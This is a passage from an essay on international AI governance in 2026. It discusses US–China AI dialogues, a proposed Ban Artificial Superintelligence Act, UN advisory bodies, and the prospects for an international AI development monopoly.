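The United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most, have begun talking about AI, but not about developing it together. After Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

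The United States and China went a little further when Xi came to Washington in September. The White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese State Council's statement called it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

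The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions, a narrower wording that could leave out a drone that fires on its own. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how it will work.

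Even a clear version would be difficult to check, because an inspector cannot tell by examining a missile whether a person or a program chose its target. It would be the weakest kind of rule on use, because it would provide for no inspectors and would not limit what either country may build.

Xi and Trump also disagreed publicly about restraining AI. At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump did accept that the risks needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

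Xi's position is closer to international regulation than Trump's, but it does not amount to support for a common developer. China is trying to build its own supply of AI chips, and Bessent said it had ordered few of the American ones it was allowed to buy. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Two governments that want to be self-sufficient are unlikely to hand their best chips and engineers to a third party.

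Small steps can still matter. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. In 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles. But these agreements left each side with its own weapons and laboratories, so they are a better precedent for verified limits than for a monopoly.

### Restraint without a common developer

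Some American politicians want much tighter limits on AI than Trump does. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

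A supporter of the bill could reasonably oppose a monopoly, since a monopoly might build what the bill would ban. Others might accept a ban now and a joint project later, as some proposals for a halt suggest. Counting everyone who wants to slow AI down as a potential supporter of an international developer would greatly overstate its chances.

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. Such an agency would inspect companies' work rather than do the work itself. By March 2024, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper, the search for a single institution had faded, and many people expected several overlapping ones. The paper argues that AI raises too many different problems for one global body. This objection is weaker against a monopoly, which would have one main job and could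 leave standards and scientific advice to others.

The United Nations has taken up the advisory work. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel, help for countries with little AI expertise, and better coordination. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can restrict what anyone builds. The following month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

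| Measure | What it would restrain | Who would build the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Nothing so far | Developers in each country |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Major military operations without human involvement | Developers in each country |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and its listed precursors in the United States | Nobody in the United States |
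| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing | Developers in each country |
| International monopoly | Advanced development by anyone else | One international body |

An international monopoly has less official support in December 2026 than it had in 1946, when the United States itself proposed one. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states would consider it only if their common interest in reducing competition became acute, or if a monopoly emerged without anyone planning it.

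A serious accident could change governments' minds, but not necessarily in favour of a monopoly. Bostrom points out that if the United States and China ever became willing to close their own projects in favour of a joint one, they might also be willing to let a single company with foreign shareholders take the lead. They might also agree to stop, and so avoid arguing over who should run the project. Supporters of a monopoly would have to persuade frightened governments that the world needed the most advanced AI soon enough to justify building it together.
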